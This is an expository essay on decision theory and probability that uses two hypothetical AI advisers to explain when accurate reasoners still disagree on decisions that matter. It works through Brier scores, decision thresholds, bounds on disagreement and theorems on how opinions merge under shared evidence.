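# When highly accurate reasoners still disagree on decision-relevant questions

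## What does it mean for accurate reasoners to disagree where it matters?

Two reasoners disagree when they assign different probabilities to the same proposition. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied when such differences should disappear, and the question now also arises for AI systems that advise people. Suppose two AI advisers, A and B, have each answered the same 10,000 questions. Their probabilities are nearly the same on 9,999 of them, and both advisers did very well on the answers people could check. The remaining question is whether it is safe to start a large engineering project that can't be undone once it begins. A would stop the project and B would go ahead. Their track records give people almost no basis for choosing between them, but whether the project goes ahead depends on which adviser people follow.

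### Credences and evidence

A credence is the probability that a reasoner assigns to a proposition. The prior is the credence before the reasoner takes some evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. In its odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the proposition is true, divided by its probability if the proposition is false.

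Suppose A starts with a credence of 2% that the project is dangerous, and an inspection then produces a warning. Inspections of this type produce warnings for 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 8. A's prior odds of 2 to 98 become 16 to 98, which gives a posterior of 16/114, or about 14%. B reads the same report and accepts the same error rates, but starts from a prior of 0.1%. B also does the arithmetic correctly and reaches a posterior of about 0.8%.

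### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that even a forecaster who states the true probability of every event does not generally score 0. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is p² − 2pq + q. Its minimum is q − q², reached when p = q, so the lowest expected score for a fair coin flip is 0.25.

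Subtracting this unavoidable part leaves (p − q)². Its average over all questions is the excess error: the average squared distance between a reasoner's credences and the best probabilities the available information allows. (Hoessly writes of true probabilities. The project either is dangerous or is not, so there q has to mean the best probability that anyone could reach on the available information.)

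Because the Brier score squares errors, moderate errors add little to it. A forecast ten percentage points from the true probability adds 0.01 to the expected score. By comparison, the expected score is 0.07 higher for an event of probability 20% than for one of probability 10%, even when both forecasts equal the true probabilities. Hoessly also simulated populations whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exact knowledge of every risk gave a median Brier score of 0.167, and random errors of up to twenty percentage points in either direction raised it only to 0.179. In the project example, if A's 14% is the best available probability, B's answer of 0.8% adds about 0.018 to B's expected score on that question.

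A reasoner is calibrated if events to which they give probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. A low Brier score does not guarantee calibration. In one of Hoessly's simulated clinical populations, a model that overstated risks by ten points had a median score of 0.064. In another, where outcomes were harder to foresee, a model whose risk estimates were all exactly right scored 0.168. Calibrated reasoners can also disagree with each other. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated. A second forecaster, who says 60% on half the mornings and 0% on the others, is also calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days in the first group and none in the second. The two forecasters disagree every day.

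### The decision threshold

The person who has to approve the project needs to know at what credence the better choice switches from going ahead to stopping. There are two possible mistakes. Stopping a safe project is a false alarm, with cost L1. Going ahead with a dangerous one is a miss, with cost L2. Each cost is the extra loss compared with the right choice in the same circumstances. If p is the credence that the project is dangerous, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L1, and going ahead has an expected cost of p × L2. The two are equal when

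p = L1 / (L1 + L2).

The decision threshold is the probability of disaster above which stopping is the better choice. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as a needless cancellation, the threshold is 1%. A's estimate of 14% is above the threshold, and B's estimate of 0.8% is below it.

Medicine uses the same formula with different symbols. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Substituting L1 for H and L2 for B gives the threshold above.

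The best action may therefore go against the more probable answer. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes a card company that loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent transaction and earns 2% when it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a transaction is worth $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 in annoyance if it was legitimate. The company should then refuse a $1,000 transaction once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 transaction only once it passes about 23%. At a 10% probability of fraud, it should refuse the $1,000 transaction and approve the $50 one, although both are probably legitimate.

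A proposition is decision-relevant when the credences in dispute fall on different sides of a decision threshold, or would after a slight change. Whether a proposition meets this test depends on the decision as much as on the credences. If a disaster were only as bad as a needless cancellation, the threshold would be 50% and both advisers would recommend going ahead.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the expected loss from choosing wrongly, which is the distance between the best credence and the threshold, multiplied by L1 + L2. If the best credence is 14%, the expected loss from following B is about 13 times the loss from cancelling a safe project. If the best credence were 1.1% and B's were 0.9%, B's advice would still be wrong, but the expected loss would be a tenth of the loss from cancelling a safe project. Opposite advice from two reasoners therefore matters little when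 both their credences are very close to the threshold.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) presents the Brier score as proportional to the loss from acting on a forecaster's probabilities, averaged evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1. To see why, suppose the two costs are scaled to add up to 1, so that a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and the threshold is c. If a forecaster gives probability s to an event that does not happen, everyone whose threshold is below s acts needlessly and loses c. Adding up those losses over all thresholds from 0 to s gives s²/2, which is half the Brier penalty. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows the same relation by plotting the loss at each cost ratio as a curve, with the Brier score as the area underneath.

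The person deciding on the project is at a single point on that curve. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) notes that an individual decision-maker "typically faces a particular tradeoff". Results can be good on average across all tradeoffs but bad at that one. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the thresholds that are plausible for the decision, for example 5% to 20% in some clinical settings. This is better when the evaluator knows the range in advance. Plain accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, is worse because it fixes the threshold at 50%. A and B would both answer "safe", so an accuracy measure would record no disagreement. Accuracy was nonetheless the most common measure at two of the three 2024 research conferences that Flores and colleagues reviewed.

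### Agreement about what?

Advisers can agree about future observations, such as what the instruments will show and what the inspectors will report. They can also agree about the hidden state that explains those observations, which here is whether the foundations are sound. This is called the payoff-relevant state because it determines how well each action turns out. Finally, they can agree about what to do.

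If A and B agree about the state, and about which readings each state makes likely, they will agree about the readings. But they can also agree about the readings while disagreeing about the state. Suppose both expect the sensors to stay quiet during a year of trials. B expects this because B thinks the foundations are sound, while A thinks a crack may be growing below the depth the sensors reach. If the year is quiet, both forecasts will be right. Similarly, two AI systems could agree on everything people can check in the next few months and still disagree about an action's consequences five years later.

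Reasoners can differ widely about the state of the world and still agree about what to do. If the threshold for stopping the project is 1%, a reasoner at 5% and another at 60% would both stop it. Reasoners at 0.8% and 1.2% would give opposite advice, even though they hold almost the same view of the foundations.

People also choose differently because they care about different things. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the medical threshold to represent how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Doubling that weight doubles the threshold, so two patients with identical beliefs can reasonably make opposite choices. These differences enter through L1 and L2. To isolate the disagreement in belief, we can assume that A and B accept the same values for L1 and L2, including the ratio of 99 to 1. They then differ only in their beliefs, 14% against 0.8%.

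### The expectation of convergence

Many people expect this remaining disagreement to shrink as reasoners get better, until they share one set of beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of this view in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Predictions can be tested against what happens, and there is only one reality to test them against. As a mind gets better at prediction, it puts more of its probability on what actually occurs, so two minds that start with the same information will "tend to converge on the same predictions" as they improve. For example, any good model of a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or black, not plaid. Steering need not converge in this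 way, because minds can be equally skilled at it and still pursue different outcomes, as when two equally good generals fight for opposite sides.

This is the same division as the one between p and the costs L1 and L2, and the argument is convincing for the webcam. The argument's examples of prediction are things a forecaster soon sees, such as the colour of the sky, the next word on a web page or a street sign on the way to the airport. The project offers at most one outcome, after the decision, and if A prevails nobody will learn what would have happened. Extending the conclusion to the project requires the further premise that whatever makes a mind good at the forecasts it can check also fixes its credence in the one it cannot. That premise has some support, since a mind that predicts soil, concrete and sensors well probably understands foundations. But it needs a separate defence, which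 the argument from scoring does not provide.

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, defend a version that covers hidden states directly. They treat a dispute as a question about which of many possible worlds is the real one, whether it concerns the age of a car, the correctness of quantum mechanics or which political candidate is more likely to bring prosperity. They conclude that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. Reasoners have a common prior if they would hold the same credences given the same information. Cowen and Hanson show that relaxing many of the theory's other assumptions gives similar results, but they single out this one as making a big difference. A and B do not satisfy it, because they started from 2% and 0.1% and read the same report. Theorems on the merging of opinions instead allow different starting points and rely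 on a growing body of shared evidence to bring the credences together.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, oppose the expectation of convergence, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that, with ample time and information and without bias or coercion, rational agents will "converge on a single, correct set of beliefs, values, or plans". They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which a geometer can keep or replace and still have a consistent geometry. Their main target is the idea of a single ethics for AI systems to follow, but they decline to assume convergence on either fact-like or opinion-like questions, whereas they say the usual view expects it on the former and tolerates divergence on the latter. Their reason is that they regard standards of evidence and justification as norms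 that vary between communities like any others.

The two sides are closer on values than the name suggests, since Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly deny that goals converge. They do disagree on matters of fact. Leibo and colleagues point to human disputes that persist despite more education, information and time to think, and to research showing that people depend on inherited techniques without understanding why they work. This is a good reason not to expect human societies to reach consensus through discussion. It is weaker evidence about ideal conditions, which no society has met, and weaker still about A and B, who accept the same report and error rates and so agree on what counts as evidence. Leibo and colleagues also allow that better information and deliberation could resolve some disagreements. They recommend studying convergence empirically, which leaves open that it holds for some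 questions and fails for others.

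## How much disagreement does a low average error allow?

The expectation that accurate reasoners will converge is partly arithmetic. If two reasoners are both close to the best available probabilities, they must also be close to each other. But this holds for the average over all questions, so they can still be far apart on a few.

### From average error to disagreement

Let p be the best available probability of a proposition, and let a and b be A's and B's credences. The gap a − b equals A's error, a − p, minus B's error, b − p. The excess errors e1 and e2 are the averages of these squared errors. Squaring the gap and averaging over all propositions gives

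average squared gap = e1 + e2 − 2 × (average product of the two errors).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product cannot fall below −√(e1 × e2). It follows that

average squared gap ≤ (√e1 + √e2)².

Suppose A and B are at least d apart on some share of the propositions. Those propositions add at least that share times d² to the average squared gap, so the share is at most (√e1 + √e2)² / d².

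For example, if both excess errors are 0.0025, equivalent to a typical error of five percentage points, the average squared gap is at most 0.01. The advisers can then be 50 points apart on at most 0.01/0.25 = 4% of propositions, or 400 out of 10,000.

This limit can't be tightened without more information, because some pairs of advisers reach it. Suppose that on 400 of 10,000 questions, the best probability is 50%, but A says 75% and B says 25%. On the other 9,600, both give the best probability. Each adviser then has a squared error of 0.0625 on 4% of the questions, for an average of 0.0025 across all of them.

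In this example the two errors are equal and opposite, so the midpoint between the advisers is always right. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity that covers the general case, in which the average squared gap equals twice the sum of the two errors minus four times the error of the midpoint. Two accurate reasoners can therefore disagree this much only if averaging their answers would remove most of their error. The limit in the example falls from 4% to 2% if their errors are unrelated, and to zero if they make the same mistakes.

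Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Eaton and colleagues consider two learners that each combine k models, drawn independently from the same source. The expected squared gap between their predictions is at most four times the average improvement from doubling k. If nearly all the available models are useless, doubling k barely helps, so the learners agree closely even though both predict badly.

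To apply the limit to real advisers, we need to know their excess errors, which can't be determined from a track record. As Aldous and Bruss (2023) explain in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, the unavoidable part of the Brier score is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Comparing two scores therefore shows who has the larger excess error, but not how large either error is. If both advisers score 0.1, their excess errors could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. At 0.1, the formula allows a 50-point gap on 160% of the propositions, so it doesn't rule out a gap that large on every one. The gap is easier to measure because it requires only the two sets of answers. By the identity above, an average squared gap of 0.01 means that the two excess errors add up to at least 0.005.

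When answers are either right or wrong and two models disagree on an item, at least one of them is wrong. Two models with accuracy a can therefore differ on at most 2(1 − a) of the items, which is 20 out of 10,000 for models that are 99.9% accurate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example that reaches this limit. It has 100 cases in four groups of 25, and four classifiers that each get a different group wrong. Each classifier is 75% accurate, but any two differ on 50 cases, and there is no case on which all four agree. The limit doesn't show how often real language models differ, which has to be measured.

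### Small sets of questions

These limits don't determine which questions the advisers disagree about. Suppose the questions that decide what to do make up a share w of the total. An adviser's average error on those questions is at most e/w, even if all of the adviser's error falls there. With e = 0.0025 and w = 0.002, or 20 questions out of 10,000, this gives 1.25. A squared error can never exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out. An adviser could give probability 0 to 20 things that are certain to happen and stay within the overall error limit, even with some error on the other 9,980 questions.

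To guarantee an average squared error of at most 0.01 on any 20 of the questions, the overall excess error would have to be 0.00002 or less, a typical error of under half a percentage point. An overall error of 0.0025 guarantees 0.01 only on sets that contain at least a quarter of the questions. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes a related measure of robustness, the smallest subgroup size at which a model's worst-case performance is still acceptable. Evaluators estimate this size from the model's losses on individual cases, so it can be much smaller than the size that the average alone guarantees.

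The same problem affects right-or-wrong scores. A model that is 99.9% accurate makes ten mistakes in 10,000 answers, and all ten may be among the 20 that matter. Checking for this can take a lot of data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, estimating the average loss on the worst share α of cases takes about 1/α times as much data as estimating the overall average equally precisely, or 500 times as much for the worst 0.2%.

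Minimising a model's average loss does not guarantee low loss in every subgroup, so developers can instead minimise its loss on the worst subgroup of a given size. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) did this in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, and their models did well on unseen subgroups in tasks such as predicting wine quality and reoffending. This helps when the training data include cases like the ones that will matter, with known outcomes, but A and B have no such cases for a project that nobody has tried.

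### Why the deciding questions tend to be hard

The e/w limit describes the worst case. If the deciding questions were a random sample of all questions, a reasoner's expected error on them would equal the overall average. But people don't choose at random what to deliberate about. For example, the project's managers won't meet to discuss whether concrete is heavier than water, although the whole design depends on the answer.

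A result in Reid and Williamson (2009), *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, helps to explain the selection. Someone who knows the best probability p and chooses accordingly still faces an expected loss equal to the smaller of (1 − p) × L1 and p × L2. Learning the answer for certain would be worth the same amount. That amount is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at the decision threshold. At the project's cost ratio of 99 to 1, settling the question is worth about 1% of the cost of a cancellation when p is 0.01%, but 99% of that cost when p is 1%. People therefore have good reason to spend their time on questions that the evidence has not settled, which are disproportionately the hard ones.

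A reasoner can achieve a low average error mostly by doing well on questions other than the ones that matter for a decision. Suppose an adviser's average squared error is 0.0005 on 9,980 easy questions and 0.25 on 20 hard ones. The average over all 10,000 questions is about 0.001, and the two groups contribute about equally to it. The adviser could cut that average by about a quarter by halving the error on the easy questions, without improving on any of the hard ones.

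Medical imaging provides some evidence that disagreement is concentrated in this way. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several neural networks on each of five types of image, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. In almost every case, the copies' accuracies were statistically indistinguishable. The share of images on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. The copies mostly agreed on images that they usually classified correctly. But they also agreed on some images they all got wrong, so agreement does not prove that a question is easy.

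The selection argument applies only to questions that people stop to consider. Many important decisions rest on propositions that nobody disputes, and accurate reasoners will usually agree on those. On a hard question, the argument removes the reason to expect A's and B's errors to be as low as their averages, but it doesn't show how far apart they will be.

### What a good score implies for one decision

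A scoring rule is proper if reasoners get the best expected score by stating their actual credences. The Brier score is proper. *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) explains a 1989 theorem by M. J. Schervish that connects such rules to decisions. People who do not yet know which decisions they will face can average their losses over all possible thresholds, weighting each by its probability and its stakes. Any such average is a proper scoring rule, and, with minor exceptions, every proper scoring rule is such an average.

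The Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Which rule is better depends on the decisions the forecaster will face. Levinstein notes that credences of 1% and 0.01% in a house fire have very different implications for buying insurance, while one in a million and one in ten million are practically equivalent.

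The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster looks better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of solar flares. A Korean agency had a better Brier score than a group at Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but the agency's logarithmic score was infinitely bad because at least once it had given probability zero to what then happened. The US forecasts did better than the Korean ones at every decision threshold, so anyone choosing between those two should prefer the US forecasts, however they weigh false alarms against missed flares.

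Without that kind of dominance, an adviser can score well and still make consistently bad decisions at one threshold. Suppose an adviser says 0% for each of many projects whose best available probability of disaster is 5%. The adviser's excess error is only 0.0025, and their expected Brier score is 0.05, compared with 0.0475 for a perfect forecaster. With a threshold of 1%, the adviser recommends going ahead every time. The expected loss is 4.95 × L1 per project, compared with 0.95 × L1 for someone who ignored all forecasts and cancelled every project. An adviser who said 10% each time would have the same excess error but would correctly recommend stopping every time.

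Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, proves that no fixed multiple of the Brier excess error limits the loss at a single threshold. If the best probability is below the threshold and the credence is equally far above it, halving both distances halves the loss but quarters the squared error. The average loss does have a weaker limit of (L1 + L2) × √e, where e is the excess error. For an excess error of 0.0025 and a threshold of 1%, this limit is 5 × L1 per decision. The adviser who always said 0% lost 4 × L1, which is close to that limit.

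### The cost of acting on the wrong credence

The same reasoning also provides some reassurance. Suppose the best probability is p and someone acts on a credence q. The error costs nothing unless the threshold lies between p and q. If it does, the cost is, as before, (L1 + L2) times the distance from p to the threshold, and that distance cannot exceed the gap between p and q. The expected cost of acting on q is therefore at most

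(L1 + L2) × |p − q|.

*When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) uses this argument to put an upper limit on the loss from an AI agent's errors in deciding when to use a skill. The same argument applies to advisers whose predictions nearly coincide. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows that such advisers may still choose different actions in many cases.

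Aldous and Bruss give the example of a couple choosing between an outdoor and an indoor wedding venue. Suppose being indoors on a dry day would cost them the equivalent of $1,000, and being outdoors in the rain $3,000. They should book indoors if the probability of rain is above 25%. One forecaster says 24% and another says 27%, so their forecasts favor different venues. If one of them is exactly right, following the other costs at most $4,000 × 0.03 = $120. The cost is $80 if the right answer is 27%, and $40 if it is 24%.

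Small errors do even less harm on average across many decisions with varied thresholds. Aldous and Bruss show that the expected loss then shrinks with the square of the error, because a smaller error is less likely to put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold and leads to a smaller loss when it does. They exclude unlikely events with large consequences, for which they say squared error is clearly the wrong measure.

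The engineering project is an event of that kind. Suppose a needless cancellation costs $10 million and a disaster $990 million, which keeps the threshold at 1%. Two advisers at 0.9% and 3.9% are three points apart, like the wedding forecasters, but the limit on the cost is now $30 million. The expected cost of going ahead is $29 million higher than that of stopping if 3.9% is right, and $1 million lower if 0.9% is right. L1 + L2 equals L1 divided by the threshold, so a low threshold makes small gaps expensive. At 1%, each percentage point between the advisers can cost as much as a needless cancellation. For A and B, at 14% and 0.8%, the limit is $132 million.

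## When does shared evidence bring different beliefs together?

Reasoners who disagree can look at more evidence together. Suppose two people watch the same coin without knowing how often it lands heads. A common way to represent their uncertainty is a Beta prior, written Beta(a, b), which spreads credence over the possible long-run frequencies of heads. After k heads in n tosses, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of

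(a + k) / (a + b + n).

A Beta(a, b) prior works like a record of a heads and b tails from before the experiment. One person starts with Beta(1, 1), which gives heads a probability of 0.50, and another starts with Beta(8, 2), which gives 0.80. After they see 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, their probabilities are 601/1,002 and 608/1,010, or about 0.600 and 0.602.

More inspections would have a similar effect on A and B. Bayes' rule multiplies both advisers' odds by the same likelihood ratio, so A's odds that the project is dangerous stay about 20 times B's. But a factor of 20 makes little difference to credences near 0 or 1. A second independent warning would take A to 57% and B to 6%, both above the 1% threshold, and after six warnings both would be above 99%. If the next two inspections found nothing instead, A would drop to 0.8% and agree with B that the project should go ahead. Shared evidence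 can therefore settle the decision well before it brings the credences together, if people can get it before the project starts.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) traces the idea that forecasters' opinions grow closer as they get more information back to Bruno de Finetti in 1937. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem in 1962. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) paraphrases it as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

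The theorem concerns two reasoners with probability distributions P and Q over infinite sequences of observations. Both see the same growing sequence and update by Bayes' rule. Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The theorem measures their disagreement by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. Stewart and Nielsen state in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* that this distance between the two posteriors goes to zero with probability one according to Q. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both reasoners give this convergence a probability of one.

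The words "according to Q" matter because two people can disagree about how likely their opinions are to merge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives an example in which one person is certain that a coin lands heads less than half the time, while another considers every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first is certain that their opinions will merge, but the second gives this a probability of 50%.

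The theorem doesn't quite cover even the opening example if the coin has a fixed frequency of, say, exactly 0.6. Both people spread their credence over a continuous range, so each gives probability zero to any exact value, and the theorem allows exceptions that have probability zero. QuantEcon points out that showing their beliefs merge in this case requires a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

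Total variation distance is a demanding measure because it covers every future event, however remote. After the 1,000 tosses, the two people's probabilities for the next toss differ by only 0.2 percentage points. But one person gives about a 50% probability that the long-run frequency of heads is above 0.6, and the other gives about 55%. Those probabilities will also converge, but that takes many more tosses.

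All these events are about the observations themselves. Merging extends to beliefs about a hidden state, such as whether the project's foundations are sound, only if the observations would eventually reveal that state.

The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that if infinitely many incompatible events can be listed one by one, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice don't require this. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that reasoners can satisfy Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions and still disagree persistently. They also describe a second way to read the theorem, in which Q is the process that produces the data. On this reading, a reasoner whose prior is compatible with that process will eventually make accurate predictions.

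### Why beliefs merge

The proof uses the likelihood ratio Z(n), which is the probability that Q gave to the first n observations divided by the probability that P gave to them. According to P, the expected value of this ratio after the next observation always equals its current value. This makes Z(n) a martingale, and a martingale that can't go below zero converges to a limit with probability one.

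Absolute continuity ensures that this limit, Z, is the likelihood ratio for the whole infinite sequence, and that according to Q it is greater than zero. The total variation distance after n observations is

(P's expected value of |Z − Z(n)|, given the data so far) / (2 × Z(n)).

The numerator goes to zero as Z(n) settles, and the denominator approaches a positive number, so the distance goes to zero. If the reasoners continued to disagree substantially about the future, new observations would keep favoring one or the other, and the ratio would keep moving.

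In the coin example, the second person's prior gave the 1,000 observed tosses about 0.81 times the probability that the first person's prior did. That ratio would stay near 0.81 if 60% of later tosses were heads, so the data hardly favor either prior. The two people agree about the next toss, but they have not learned which of them started with the more sensible beliefs.

Shared evidence can increase disagreement before ending it. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible worlds. One reasoner gives each world 20%, and the other gives them 0%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%. The total variation distance between their beliefs is 0.2. An observation then shows whether the true world is among the first two or the last three. If it is among the first two, the distance rises to 0.5, because one reasoner is now certain of the second world while the other gives each of the two 50%. The average distance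 across both outcomes also rises, whichever reasoner's probabilities are used to weight them. A second observation identifies the world and ends the disagreement. Two advisers who move apart after reading the same report may therefore both be reasoning correctly, and may still agree later.

### Weaker agreement and uncertain evidence

Later versions of the theorem change what the reasoners agree about or what kind of evidence they receive. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version for credences in the sentences of a formal language that includes arithmetic. If two reasoners give probability zero to the same sentences, and the evidence distinguishes all the possible worlds the language can describe, their credences in all sentences merge.

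Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied several senses of merging to understand whether players in long games learn to predict each other. Weak merging only requires reasoners to agree about a fixed number of future observations, such as the next ten. It can happen without absolute continuity, which they also proved is necessary for full merging.

QuantEcon illustrates the difference with a series of measurements whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. One reasoner expects every measurement to be centred on 0. The other expects the mth to be centred on 2/√m, so the first is centred on 2 and the hundredth on 0.2. After 100 measurements, their probabilities for any event involving only the next one differ by at most 0.08, and this gap keeps shrinking. But the small differences add up over an endless series, so there is always some event in the distant future that one reasoner considers certain and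 the other impossible. Weak merging is therefore enough for a decision that depends on next week's readings, but may not be enough for one that depends on effects that accumulate slowly over decades, such as wear on a structure.

Evidence is often uncertain as well. Suppose the inspector's report reaches A and B as a poor copy, and both end up 90% sure that it contains a warning. Bayes' rule in its usual form doesn't apply, because it requires them to be certain of what they learned. Under a generalisation called Jeffrey conditioning, the credence A would have after a warning (14%) gets a weight of 90%, and the credence A would have after a clean report (0.45%) gets a weight of 10%, so A's new credence is 12.7%.

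Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, proves that merging still occurs when evidence is uncertain but "solid", meaning that both reasoners adopt the same new probabilities for what they observed, as A and B did with the 90%. Merging doesn't generally occur when evidence is "fluid", meaning that the same experience leaves reasoners with different probabilities for what they observed, depending on what they believed before. For example, if B had thought a warning very unlikely, the same smudged page might leave B only 60% sure that there was one. Huttegger concludes that consensus nearly always emerges in some important special cases, but that we can expect sustained rational disagreement in many others.

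Stewart and Nielsen extend Huttegger's positive result from pairs to communities. The beliefs of a whole community merge together if all its members' priors are weighted averages of a finite number of starting priors, those starting priors agree on which events have probability zero, and each pair of members meets Huttegger's conditions.

### How long it takes

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't specify how quickly beliefs merge. QuantEcon calculates the speed for two people with priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), who initially give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, the average total variation distance between their beliefs is 0.52 after 100 tosses, 0.18 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 10,000. The distance after n tosses is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many tosses. Their disagreement about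 the next toss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

Beliefs merge most slowly when the truth is something one reasoner considered very unlikely. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins, with frequencies drawn from the first person's prior. After 2,000 tosses, the distance was still 0.30 or more for about a third of them. It fell most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, which the second person had considered very unlikely.

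This affects decisions about rare failures. Suppose each toss is a test run of a pump, heads means the pump fails, and people should stop using it if the probability of failure is above 1%. If the pump never fails, the first person's probability drops below 1% after 92 runs and the second person's after 792. For the 700 runs in between, they give opposite advice even though both reason correctly from the same evidence.

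A more general limit on errors depends on how much credence a reasoner initially gave to the truth. Suppose the prior is spread over several possible processes, and the true one has weight w. The reasoner's probability for any sequence of observations is a weighted average of the probabilities under each process, so it is at least w times the probability under the true process. Taking logarithms, the reasoner's total logarithmic score can be worse than that of someone who knew the true process by at most

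ln(1/w).

This holds however long the sequence is. For w of one in a million, the limit is 13.8.

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the total expected squared error can't exceed the same limit, 13.8. In a yes-or-no prediction, a gap of g from the true probability adds 2g² to the total, because the error is counted on both answers. A gap of 0.5 adds 0.5, so the expected number of predictions with a gap at least that large is at most 13.8/0.5, or about 28. For gaps of at least 0.1 the limit is about 690, and for gaps of at least 0.01 it is about 69,000. The limit for small gaps matters most when the decision threshold is low.

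If two reasoners each gave the true process one chance in a million, they can both be wrong in opposite directions, but the expected number of predictions on which they differ by at least 0.5 is at most about 110. This limit does not grow with the number of predictions, so it is a strong result for people who make millions of them.

However, the weight w can be far smaller than one in a million. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies the limit to Ray Solomonoff's prior, which covers every process a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. A process whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of roughly 2 to the power −K, so a weight of one in a million corresponds to a program of only about 20 bits. For a program of 1,000 bits, the limit is 693, which allows an expected 1,386 predictions with a gap of at least 0.5.

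The limit also doesn't show when the errors will happen. Suppose a reasoner gives one chance in a million to the true process, under which the project fails. The reasoner gives the rest of the credence to a process that matches the true one until the project starts, but under which the project succeeds. The reasoner will predict perfectly for years and then give failure a probability of one in a million. That one mistake uses up the entire limit of 13.8. The average errors discussed earlier don't show when mistakes will happen either.

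The limit on total error implies only that the error remaining after some data have arrived eventually goes to zero. For Solomonoff's prior, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) derives a stronger limit on this remaining error, based on how much complexity the data so far have left unexplained. In one case, the original limit allows up to a million errors, but the new one allows only a small fixed number after the first observation. The paper reports no similar results for priors in general. The stronger limit also wouldn't help with the project, because the earlier data contain no sign of how the two processes will differ.

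### Forecasters who pass every test

Another approach is to examine the forecasters' records instead of their priors. The two rain forecasters described earlier were both calibrated, although one said 30% every morning and the other said either 60% or 0%. But the first was not calibrated on the mornings when the second said 60%, since it rained on 60% of those days. A stricter test would require calibration on selected groups of cases as well as overall.

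*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes a result that Philip Dawid proved in 1985. If two forecasters are calibrated on every subset of cases that a computer could select, they must approximately agree on all but a finite number of cases in an infinite sequence.

Suppose both forecasters' probabilities of rain are computable, and the first forecaster's is at least ten points higher than the second's on infinitely many days. A computer can select those days by comparing the two forecasts each morning. If both forecasters were calibrated on the selected days, the long-run frequency of rain would match both of their average forecasts. But those averages are at least ten points apart, so at least one forecaster must be miscalibrated on those days.

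Dawid's theorem doesn't limit disagreement in finite data, because the exceptions it allows can include every case seen so far. Calibration on a selected group also concerns long-run frequencies, which a group containing one project doesn't have. Vovk calls Dawid's notion of merging rather weak for related reasons, and proves a version that applies after any number of cases.

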